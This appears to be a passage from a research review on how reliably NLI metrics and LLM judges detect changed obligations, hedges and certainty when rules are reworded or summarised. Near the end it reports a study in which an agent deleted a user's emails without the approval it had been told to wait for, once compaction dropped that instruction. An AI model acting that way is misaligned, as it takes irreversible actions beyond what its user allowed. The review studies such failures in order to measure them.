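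In one example, the premise is "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" and the hypothesis is "Sweat built up upon his face." A rewording of the hypothesis is "The sweat had built up on his face." If the premise entails the hypothesis and the hypothesis entails the rewording, the premise must also entail the rewording. A model that accepts the first two entailments and rejects the third is inconsistent, whatever the correct labels are.

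The researchers tested six models trained on MNLI. For 12.9 percent of the MNLI pairs, at least one of the five rewordings changed the label. On other datasets, the average was 23.7 percent. Two people judged 99 of 100 sampled rewordings equivalent to the originals, so faulty rewordings can explain only a small part of these label changes. Larger models were only slightly more consistent, with a rate of 13.8 percent for the smallest DeBERTa model and 11.5 percent for the two larger ones.

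Arakelyan and colleagues overstate the problem when they report that more than half of the changes went to the opposite label, because they counted every change from neutral as drastic, and neutral has no opposite. Among MNLI pairs labelled as entailments, 13.4 percent changed label, but only 2.8 percent changed to contradiction. The low rate of contradiction doesn't help a paraphrase check that requires entailment, since such a check rejects neutral pairs too.

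The rate for a single rewording is lower than the rate for at least one of five, and for the entailed pairs it must lie between 2.7 and 13.4 percent. A real check would probably make more errors. These rewordings were very close to the originals, sharing about 13 of 14 words on MNLI, and the selection step had already removed every rewording that the model failed to recognise as equivalent. That failure is what causes a false rejection in a bidirectional check.

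### What kind of entailment do the models learn?

The perspiration example depends on the consistency condition that if *a* entails *b* and *b* entails *c*, then *a* entails *c*. Blanck and colleagues tested this and similar conditions on a RoBERTa-based model trained mainly on SNLI. They made new pairs by recombining sentences from pairs the model had labelled correctly, so that logic alone restricted which labels the new pairs could have.

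The model's predictions were consistent with the chain of entailments in 96.8 percent of 2,975 cases. If failures were independent, about 15 percent of sets of five attempts would include at least one. That is close to the 13 percent on MNLI and 19 percent on SNLI that Arakelyan and colleagues found for entailed pairs, although the models and sentences were different.

Swapping the premise and the hypothesis gave less tidy results. The table shows the new labels in percent.

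| Label before the swap | Entailment after | Contradiction after | Neutral after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 8.4 | 2.4 | 89.1 |
| Contradiction | 0.4 | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Neutral | 12.8 | 8.7 | 78.5 |

On the standard reading of the labels, two sentences contradict each other if no possible situation makes both true, so their order doesn't matter. The model broke this symmetry a fifth of the time. Blanck and colleagues therefore prefer a reading on which a premise must be possible before it can entail or contradict anything. A possible sentence can then contradict an impossible one but not vice versa, so a contradiction implies only that the swapped pair is not an entailment. The model satisfied this condition in 99.6 percent of cases.

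The second condition is much easier to satisfy because it excludes only one of the three labels. Some of the asymmetry also comes from awkward wording. The researchers examined 50 contradictions that became neutral after the swap, and in 25 of them the new premise mentioned "the man" or similar before the hypothesis introduced "a man". Only 8 of 50 pairs that remained contradictions had this wording.

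If models do learn this reading, a backward-only check would reject a rewording that imposes conflicting duties, because an impossible premise then entails nothing.

The first row of the table matters more for false rejections. SNLI's entailed hypotheses usually contain less information than the captions, and the model predicted that only 8.4 percent of these entailments also held in reverse. Such training data contains few pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, which may be one reason why Baral's NLI model gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78.

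### Choosing the paraphrase over the near-copy

The best evidence for NLI metrics comes from tests that compare a metric's scores for two texts. Chen and Eger give examples in which an established metric scored a near-copy with an error above a faithful paraphrase, while an NLI metric scored the paraphrase higher. COMET, in the last row, is a metric trained on human ratings of translations.

| Error in the near-copy | Established metric | Its scores (paraphrase, near-copy) | NLI scores (paraphrase, near-copy) |
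|---|---|---|---|
| "He" became "she" | BERTScore | 0.980, 0.982 | 0.951, 0.000 |
| 1.3 million became 6.9 million | BLEURT | 0.682, 0.767 | 0.783, 0.000 |
| "Not" added | COMET | 1.067, 1.086 | 0.974, 0.044 |

When Chen and Eger used paraphrases whose wording differed much more from the original, the accuracy of NLI metrics fell by about 2 points, while the accuracy of other metrics fell by up to 15.

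However, an NLI metric that scores the paraphrase at 0.30 and the near-copy at 0.10 passes this test, even though a check with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both. The examples above show the NLI metric at its best, but a cut-off of 0.8 would still reject the faithful paraphrase about the 1.3 million, where the only change was writing the number out in words.

Chen and Eger also combined the two kinds of metric. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the weighted average

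C = w·N + (1 − w)·M

where N is the NLI score, M is the other metric's score and w is the weight of the NLI score. With w = 0.2, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of translations rose by about 4 percent and its accuracy on the harder test by about 24 percent. A small weight is enough because BERTScore hardly distinguishes the two candidates. In the pronoun example, leaving out the rescaling, the paraphrase gets 0.2 × 0.951 + 0.8 × 0.980 = 0.97 and the near-copy gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.79.

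Combining NLI with a similarity score helps in evaluating translations, where NLI scores alone correlated with human ratings at only about 0.45, against 0.62 for BERTScore. The combination is less useful for checking rules. Accuracy on the harder test kept rising as the NLI score's weight increased, so the similarity score mostly made small errors harder to detect.

### Fragments and long texts

NLI models learn from pairs of full sentences, and they do worse on anything shorter or longer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the year of publication. The average entailment probability over both directions was 0.29. They treat the low score as an error because both answers are correct, but the longer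 answer adds a fact, which a check on rules should detect. The model must often have missed that the long answer entails the short one, because otherwise the average would have been about 0.5 or higher.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found the same weakness in a test of hallucination detectors, where the NLI model wrongly flagged correct answers as short as "two". Policies also contain fragments, such as "No refunds after 30 days", that might fail against a full sentence with the same meaning. A developer should probably expand these into full sentences before comparing them.

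With long texts, the first risk is that an entailment check will accept an unfaithful summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel et al., 2021) describes a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source document. An NLI model that read both texts whole gave the summary an entailment probability of 0.91. Laban and colleagues then compared every document sentence with every summary sentence and kept the best score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the 0.04 exposes the unsupported sentence.

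Their simplest metric averages these scores, giving 0.67 here. In a policy of twenty rules, the average would again hide the problem, since nineteen scores of 0.98 and one of 0.04 average 0.93. Taking the lowest score avoids this but causes more false rejections. If the model wrongly rejected 5 percent of faithfully paraphrased rules, independently of each other, it would reject at least one rule in 64 percent of faithfully paraphrased twenty-rule policies.

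Splitting text into sentences also causes errors when a paraphrase divides a rule differently. Suppose someone rewrites the file-deletion rule as "The agent must not delete user files. The only exception is when the user has confirmed the deletion." The first sentence alone is an absolute prohibition, which the original does not entail, so a check that reads one sentence at a time would reject this faithful paraphrase. In Chen and Eger's test on summaries with inserted errors, the sentence-splitting metric was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the same NLI model on unsplit text.

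### Seven rewrites of long summaries

Mujahid and colleagues measured how rewording affects six metrics that check whether a source document supports a summary. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in seven ways, each meant to preserve the facts. Each metric scored every summary sentence against the source, and the summary's score was the average of its sentence scores.

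The metrics were least stable on the legal summaries, which are the closest to rules. The table shows average scores for five of the metrics. SummaC appears twice, once averaging the sentence scores and once combining them with a small trained layer. AlignScore is trained on NLI and related tasks, MiniCheck is a classifier that checks facts against documents, and UniEval answers questions about a text's quality.

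| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simple average | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's scores by about a quarter and the trained SummaC's by about a third, but did not change MiniCheck's. On the other two kinds of text, it changed no metric's average by more than 0.04. Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, though. When Mujahid and colleagues ignored the direction of the changes, the simple SummaC was one of the least stable metrics on legal text.

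MiniCheck and UniEval scored the "negated" versions less than half as high as the originals, but some of these low scores may be correct rather than false rejections. GPT-4o was supposed to write logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but it did not always preserve the meaning. In a printed example, the original states that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" and the rewrite states that they do not, so the rewrite should score low.

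Mujahid and colleagues checked their rewrites by using an NLI model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. The model labeled 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the dataset. The researchers argue that this doesn't prove the rewrites wrong, because a sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. The model could also have misclassified correct double negations. Determining which rewrites were wrong would require people to check each sentence against the long source, which the researchers considered too expensive. The drop in scores therefore can't be divided into correct and false rejections.

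For the six other rewrites, the NLI model predicted a contradiction in only 0.1 to 5.2 percent of sentences, so a check that rejected only predicted contradictions would make few false rejections. But it would also approve a change from "must" to "may", because permission to do something does not contradict a duty to do it.

### Moving the cut-off

A check with a cut-off *t* approves a rewording if its score is at least *t*. Raising *t* can only turn approvals into rejections, so it may reduce false approvals at the risk of more false rejections. As an invented example, suppose five faithful rewordings score 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.52 and 0.30, and five that change the meaning score 0.80, 0.45, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02.

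| Cut-off | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 3 |

No cut-off accepts every faithful paraphrase and rejects every altered version, because one altered version scores above three faithful ones. Separating them would require a metric that scores every faithful paraphrase above every altered version.

A strict cut-off can reject valid paraphrases. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) used a similarity cut-off that rarely accepted a wrong match. But when the researchers inspected 50 rejected matches in Hebrew, they found that 25 were acceptable, typically valid paraphrases.

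The right setting depends on which error does more harm. *ALEE* (2026) generates sentences that resemble an original but differ in meaning, so its worst error is keeping one with the same meaning. It discards any candidate that the NLI model labels equivalent or whose entailment probability exceeds 0.8 in either direction. That filter would discard many changes from "must" to "may", which a check on rules has to catch.

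Sometimes the cut-off hardly matters. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for contradictions within privacy policies. Raising the NLI cut-off for contradiction from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the confirmed cases only from 32 to 29 in one collection and from 79 to 76 in another, because most had scores near the top of the scale. Weakened duties are not contradictions, so the scores may not separate them as cleanly.

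A cut-off chosen for one set-up does not carry over to another. When Mujahid and colleagues used AlignScore to score the same unaltered legal summaries, the average rose from 0.36 with only the retrieved evidence to 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence added on each side, and to 0.64 with two.

A developer might instead let the check abstain when the result is close and send those cases to a person. This works only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested claims against retrieved evidence and required a clearer lead before giving a verdict. Accuracy on the decided claims rose from 90 to 93 percent with an NLI model trained partly on fact-checking data, but fell from 52 to 36 percent with a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, because that model was more often wrong when its lead was large.

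Requiring a text to pass a second check would catch more errors but also reject more faithful texts, the same trade-off as moving the cut-off. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), two fact-checking models were almost equally accurate, at about 77 and 76 percent, but often flagged different texts. On 5 of 14 datasets, both models flagged fewer than half of the texts that at least one of them flagged.

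The share of a check's rejections that are correct also depends on how many rewordings alter the rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewordings do, and a check rejects 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the faithful ones. It rejects 45 altered and 95 faithful rewordings, so about two thirds of its rejections are wrong.

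## Do language models used as judges catch a changed commitment?

An LLM judge can answer yes or no, which avoids having to choose a cut-off, and its instructions can state which changes matter. Baral's judge still gave the maximum score to some provisions whose legal force had changed, even though almost every other word was the same. Judges miss far more of these changes in real paraphrases, which reword most of the text.

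### The same edit in three settings

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judges notice a changed commitment, which is a change in how certain, frequent or exact a text says something is. In one source passage, a mineral inclusion holds "roughly 1.5 percent water by weight". Replacing "roughly" with "exactly" commits the writer to more, because a true value of 1.49 percent fits only the original wording.

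Kaliutau made one such change in each of 80 short English passages. Forty changed a modal expression, 29 changed a word of frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 changed the precision of a figure. The judges saw each altered sentence in three settings. In the first, the rest of the passage was unchanged. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest but copied the altered sentence word for word. The third used the same reworded passage and added a checklist to the judges' instructions.

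Four small or mid-sized models, including Gemma itself, judged whether each version preserved the source's meaning. None of the versions did, and the table shows how often the models approved them anyway.

| Judge | Rest of passage untouched | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
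| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

Qwen and GLM caught almost every changed commitment when the rest of the passage stayed the same, but missed between a quarter and a third when the surrounding sentences were reworded. Among passages with a valid answer in both settings, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge approved an edit in the otherwise unchanged passage but rejected it in the reworded one. Of the 960 answers, 36 were missing, but false approvals would still have risen for every judge whatever those answers had been.

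Frias found that similarity scores are most likely to miss a change when the altered text shares nearly all its words with the original. LLM judges do best on those pairs, so a test made only of minimal edits will overstate how reliable the judges are on full paraphrases.

Each prompt also contained a version that differed from the source only by a heading and a version that explicitly denied the source. The judges accepted 909 of the 924 heading versions and rejected every denial, so they were not simply approving everything.

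### Did the judges overlook the change or excuse it?

In at least one case, a judge noticed the change and approved the text anyway. The source sentence was "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit replaced "often" with "always". When the rest of the passage was untouched, DeepSeek rejected the edit because it altered the quantifier. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". With the checklist, it rejected the reworded passage and cited the change in frequency.

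To look for similar cases, Kaliutau searched the reasons the judges gave for wrongly approving reworded passages. Both the original word and its replacement appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 reasons, 5 of GLM's 18, 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61. These counts are only a rough guide, because a reason can contain both words without comparing them. The judges also had to keep each reason under 35 words, so they may have detected changes that they didn't mention.

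Under the basic instructions, the judge assessed whether each version preserved the meaning and would be acceptable as a "style-only" rewrite. When one word has changed, the judge only has to assess whether that word matters. A full rewording contains dozens of differences, most of them harmless, so the judge may check only whether the overall message is the same.

Kaliutau's checklist tells the judge to check facts, qualifications, negation, "possibility versus necessity", frequency, scope and causal claims, and to reject any change in certainty "even if the overall topic and gist match". This reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. Baral's judge, by contrast, became more sensitive without its list of error types, but that list deducted only one point for a single change, whereas a single change is enough for rejection under Kaliutau's checklist.

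### What the checklist result leaves open

The test included no faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so it can't show whether the checklist made the judges wrongly reject them. GLM accepted 74 of 78 versions in which only a heading had changed, but 69 of 77 when it used the checklist. The judges might well wrongly reject full paraphrases more often, since those change more of the text.

Gemma's rewording also introduced other changes. A reviewer who did not know the judges' verdicts examined 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible further change of meaning in 20. One passage presented an inference about galactic halos and filaments as fact. Some rejections under the checklist may have been for these changes rather than the planted one.

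The extra changes gave the judges more reasons to reject, so they can't easily explain why approvals rose when the judges had no checklist. Rewording could occasionally have softened the planted edit, as when one rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception. But the reviewer found the planted change clear in 22 of the 24 passages.

Gemma might have favoured its own prose, since it wrote the rewrites and approved more of them than any other judge did. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also approved 45 percent of the edits in otherwise untouched passages, and the other three judges became more lenient too.

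The audit's main limitation for safety rules is the kind of edit it tested. Kaliutau's passages make claims about the world, so "may" in them expresses uncertainty rather than permission. The printed examples all strengthen a claim, but the more worrying edits to a safety rule usually weaken it. The results also combine all three kinds of edit, so there is no separate rate for modal words. A judge that accepts "always" in place of "often" could plausibly accept "should" in place of "must", but the audit did not test this.

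### Judging each version separately

Some checks have a judge rate each text separately, then compare the ratings. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such ratings respond to small edits. They had seven judges grade whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They then converted the grades into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict the same on at least 90 percent of harmless edits, and counted how often an edit that made the claim stronger or broader changed the verdict.

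Three human annotators independently reviewed each edit without knowing which sentence was the original, and the test included only edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. The table shows the average share of edits that changed a judge's verdict.

| Edit | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5 |
| Claim extended to another domain | 44.5 |
| Condition removed | 37.9 |
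| Single observation restated as a general property | 35.8 |
| Claim extended to a wider population | 29.9 |
| Intensifier added | 23.5 |
| Hedge removed | 21.0 |
| Clauses reordered (harmless) | 8.4 |
| Register changed (harmless) | 5.3 |
| Format changed (harmless) | 2.9 |

All seven judges responded more often to edits that made a claim cover more cases than to edits that made it more certain, although the gap was tiny for one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive, changed its verdict on only 56 percent of the edits that should have changed it, and Llama 4 Scout did so on 9 percent.

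The low rates are partly due to the method. A judge might lower its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off, and it never sees the two versions side by side. A paraphrase check can avoid both problems by showing the judge both texts and asking what has changed. If a developer instead asked a model to rate each rule's strictness separately, the rating might well stay the same when a condition is removed or a verb is weakened.

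### Stronger judges and negated sentences

No published study appears to test the strongest current models as judges of changed modal verbs. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested negation on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how similar a Wikipedia extract was to a copy with one sentence changed. The change was an added "not", a different name or date, or a swap of "and" and "or".

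All seven judges penalised negation most and the swapped conjunction least. For single-sentence extracts, the average score for the negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The judges separate a sentence from its negation better than most embeddings do. But every negated sentence contained an added "not", so the judges may have reacted to the word more than to the meaning.

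Longer texts hid the change. If a judge lowered its score only in proportion to the number of altered sentences, a text of *k* sentences with one alteration would score

100 × (k − 1) / k

which is 95 for a policy of twenty one-sentence rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave average scores above this line at every length tested. For extracts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, Sol gave a score of 90 or more in 99 percent of cases, while the older GPT-4o did so in only 16 percent.

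Sol's high scores are defensible, because the prompt asked about similarity and two long texts that differ in one sentence are very similar. But a developer who used such a score to check a whole policy could approve a version in which one prohibition had become a duty. Judging each rule separately keeps the unchanged text from raising the score. Most judges were also more lenient when the sentences around the altered one came from an unrelated article, so the problem may be worse in policies, which often put rules on unrelated subjects next to each other.

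The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Gemma's average for texts with a negated sentence was 81 with the main instructions, 91 without the descriptions of each score band, and 64 with a scale based on the STS Benchmark. Even on that scale, Gemma gave 75 percent of the swaps between "and" and "or" the top rating, "completely equivalent". Such a swap can change an obligation, since requiring approval from the user *and* an administrator is much stricter than requiring it from either.

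Aksoy and colleagues also tried a more formal method. Gemma extracted a list of facts from each text, and a program measured how much the lists overlapped. Identical texts scored only 58 on average, because Gemma extracted different facts on different passes. An altered text outscored an identical one of the same length about 40 percent of the time.

When the judges scored the same single-sentence pairs twice with the same prompt, they gave the same score in only 19 to 70 percent of cases, and the average difference was 2.5 to 10.8 points. When a score is near a cut-off, the verdict could therefore depend on which run the developer used.

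### How researchers use judges as gates

Researchers often need to know whether a model's behaviour changes when only the wording of a prompt changes. They generate paraphrases automatically and keep only those that an LLM judge rates as faithful. If the judge accepts a paraphrase that changes the prompt's meaning, the researchers may mistake a sensible response to a new question for sensitivity to wording.

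*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research service that offers 68 ways to alter a text, from typing errors to full paraphrases. Llama 3.3 70B compared the original and altered texts in 313 pairs. It judged the meaning to be the same in every pair that differed only in formatting, surface conventions such as quotation marks, or padding at the edges of the text. The average score was 0.67 for all alterations meant to preserve meaning and 0.15 for control alterations that changed the content. The test also revealed two faults in the service, which Tran corrected.

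The control group is a weak test of whether a judge catches a changed commitment, because it includes alterations that insert hidden instructions, which are much easier to notice than a changed qualifier. The 313 pairs also come from only six original texts. In one printed example, the judge answered "same" when a question beginning "What is the capital of France" was changed to one beginning "Why did the capital of France". The paper cuts the second question short, so the rest may restore the original meaning, but the opening suggests that the judge missed a change.

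Tran also measured how many characters each alteration changed, to make sure that the judge was not just approving near-identical texts. This was sensible, but Kaliutau's results suggest another kind of leniency, since the judges in that study were more lenient when more of the wording had changed.

Other gates use ratings instead of verdicts. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), GPT-5 rated, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well stylistic edits preserved meaning. It gave edits that made a text wordier a score of 1.000. Human annotators can be stricter about extra words. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a majority of annotators found that the claim had changed in about two thirds of a first batch of padded sentences, because fillers such as "as is well known" assert something new.

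*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* uses Claude Sonnet 5 to check summaries of coding sessions against lists of the user's constraints, 269 in all. For each constraint, the model had to quote or paraphrase the relevant part of the summary and compare it with the requirement before choosing "preserved", "dropped" or "contradicted". None of these labels fits a constraint that survives in a weaker form. Weng and colleagues gave their human annotators "weakened" as a separate option, between "preserved" and "broken".

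### What does an approval establish?

ProtectionBench has one of the more careful checks on paraphrases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, built the benchmark to study whether models attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object about to be damaged. To test whether the results depended on wording, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase all 285 prompts, with instructions to keep the setting, physical facts, numbers and available actions.

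GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then independently judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and the task's constraints, read naturally, and changed the wording substantially. A paraphrase had to pass all four checks with both judges, and 262 of the 285 did. The researchers inspected 50 paraphrases themselves and found no change of meaning.

Asking separately about the constraints probably makes this gate stricter than Kaliutau's basic prompt. But GLM, which was also one of Kaliutau's judges, approved 23 percent of the altered passages after rewording. Nobody planted errors in the ProtectionBench paraphrases, so the number of approvals alone can't show how many bad ones the gate would have caught. The human inspection is better evidence. If the 50 inspected paraphrases were a random sample of those accepted, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to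 about 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or some 15 of the 262.

An error rate like that would matter little for Li and colleagues' purpose. They compared four models' choices on the original and paraphrased prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in any model. A few faulty paraphrases would be unlikely to change that average result, and they limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested. Someone who rewords a safety policy can't rely on averaging, because a single faulty paraphrase could change what the policy requires.

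A more direct test is to plant errors in texts that the judges have already accepted. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) did this with edited reviews that had passed a gate of two LLM judges. When the planted error changed someone's occupation or garbled the text, at most 10 percent of the reviews passed both judges again. Changes to minor facts passed in 52 to 88 percent of cases, partly because the gate's rule deliberately allowed small changes of meaning and partly because some of the planted changes were trivial.

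This gate also rejected half of the edits that human labels marked as correct. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because the judges also considered fluency and changes of meaning that the labels did not cover. Even so, requiring two judges to agree can evidently reject many good texts. The ProtectionBench figures cannot be used to measure this loss, because the 23 rejected paraphrases have no human labels.

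Human labels are also uncertain. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. One found a change in 4.7 percent of the rewrites and another in 32.7 percent. Kaliutau's edits came from a single annotator, who chose clear cases, so this disagreement probably affects the audit less than it would a test on ordinary paraphrases. On such a test, the same language model could have a low or high false-approval rate depending on whose labels counted as correct.

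## How often does rewriting change the strength of a claim or rule?

The earlier example assumed that 50 of 1,000 rewordings, or 5 percent, altered the rule. Researchers have measured rates well above that for statements of fact. When studying duties, they have mostly counted rules that disappear from a text and have rarely counted those that become weaker or stronger.

### Certainty in scientific and medical sentences

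*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a sentence when they reword it. In one case, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

Their definition starts from a function c(x) that gives the certainty of a text x between 0 and 1. For an original text x_o and a model's version x_M, the difference in certainty is

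δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

and certainty distortion is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero. Scoring each text separately can miss small differences, so Belem and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two directly. The judge did not know which text was the original and chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged each pair twice, in both orders. If the two answers favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged.

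Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests". The models also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows certainty distortion in percent.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
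|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Claude and Gemini often switched to stronger verbs common in journalism, such as "discovered", which explains some of the highest rates. But when people wrote the news texts, the same judge found a change of certainty in only 23.9 percent of the findings. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the strength of 56 percent of the findings when writing in news style, which was fewer than Haiku, but it changed 27 percent of the radiology sentences when paraphrasing, nearly the same as Haiku.

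Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama, which lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. This imbalance could arise just because hedged sentences have more room to become certain, so Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the low-certainty sentences and lowered the certainty of 20 to 50 percent of the high-certainty ones.

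### Would readers notice the difference?

To validate GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs on the same five-point scale. They often disagreed about whether a sentence had become more certain, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a single person's answers correlated with the average of the others at 0.34, so the model is a reasonable substitute for one human reader.

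The rates also give "slightly" and "clearly" equal weight, so some of the 75 percent may be shifts that many readers would not notice or mind. The share of serious changes, like the one in the lung report, is probably lower. The overall direction of the shifts is more certain than the exact percentages, because random disagreement about small differences would not favour one direction.

### Repeated rewriting and stricter prompts

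A rule may be translated, then summarised, then rewritten by a prompt optimiser. Belem and colleagues simulated this kind of chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, while change in the radiology sentences accumulated over successive paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat for all models.

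Better instructions reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added instructions to the prompts for the scientific sentences, asking the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news style. With the instruction about certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common. Distortion got worse when the models always chose the most probable next word, a setting developers often use to get consistent output.

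All these results concern epistemic modality. When a rule's condition is uncertain, as in the earlier example of a user who "may be a minor", making the condition more certain weakens the rule even though the wording sounds firmer. Belem and colleagues did not test policies or legal texts, and their rates for science and radiology differ widely, which is a reason not to assume that either rate applies to rules.

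### Do models have their own habits with "must" and "should"?

No published study appears to count how often a model changes "must" to "should", or the reverse, when it rewords a rule, but there are isolated examples. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model translating legal text into logical formulas turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation. The error came from an early prompt and did not recur with later ones. To illustrate one type of error in simplified insurance clauses, Beauchemin and colleagues give a version that misstates the customer's duty to declare claims as soon as possible.

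The words that models choose when they write freely are indirect evidence. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation in texts by people and by models on the same topics. The table shows uses per 10,000 words, averaged over two collections, one of news-based narratives and one of answers to questions.

| Expression | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
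| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Models used words of obligation less often than people overall, but used "must" and "need to" more often. For every ten uses of "should", people wrote "must" about four times and models about seven times. Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern to the formal writing that dominates training data. They found a similar pattern in negatives, with models writing "cannot" more often than people and "can't" far less often.

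If models showed the same preferences when rewording text, replacing "should" with "must" would turn advice into a duty, though replacing "have to" with "must" would do no harm. This is speculative, because a model rewording a sentence is given the original verb. The counts also include uses of "must" that express a conclusion, and the preferences depend on the kind of text. In student essays, GPT-4o used "need to" only 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the students.

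Repeated rewriting can also produce rules that are too general. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines an agent's stored advice to itself, which GPT-5 nano repeatedly rewrote. At a late stage, 21 of the 38 stored items opened with nearly the same instruction, to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a light. If the advice originally came from such tasks, rewriting had removed the condition that limited it to them and added "always".

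### Rules that disappear from summaries

There is much more evidence on the summaries made during compaction. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with the deleted inbox by asking an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In one of these 30, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

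Of the 100 summaries, 25 kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8 percent).

Wang and colleagues then inserted single constraints into much longer material, mostly about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived compaction. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them. Length made a large difference. In one set of sessions, some summarisers kept about 90 percent of the constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

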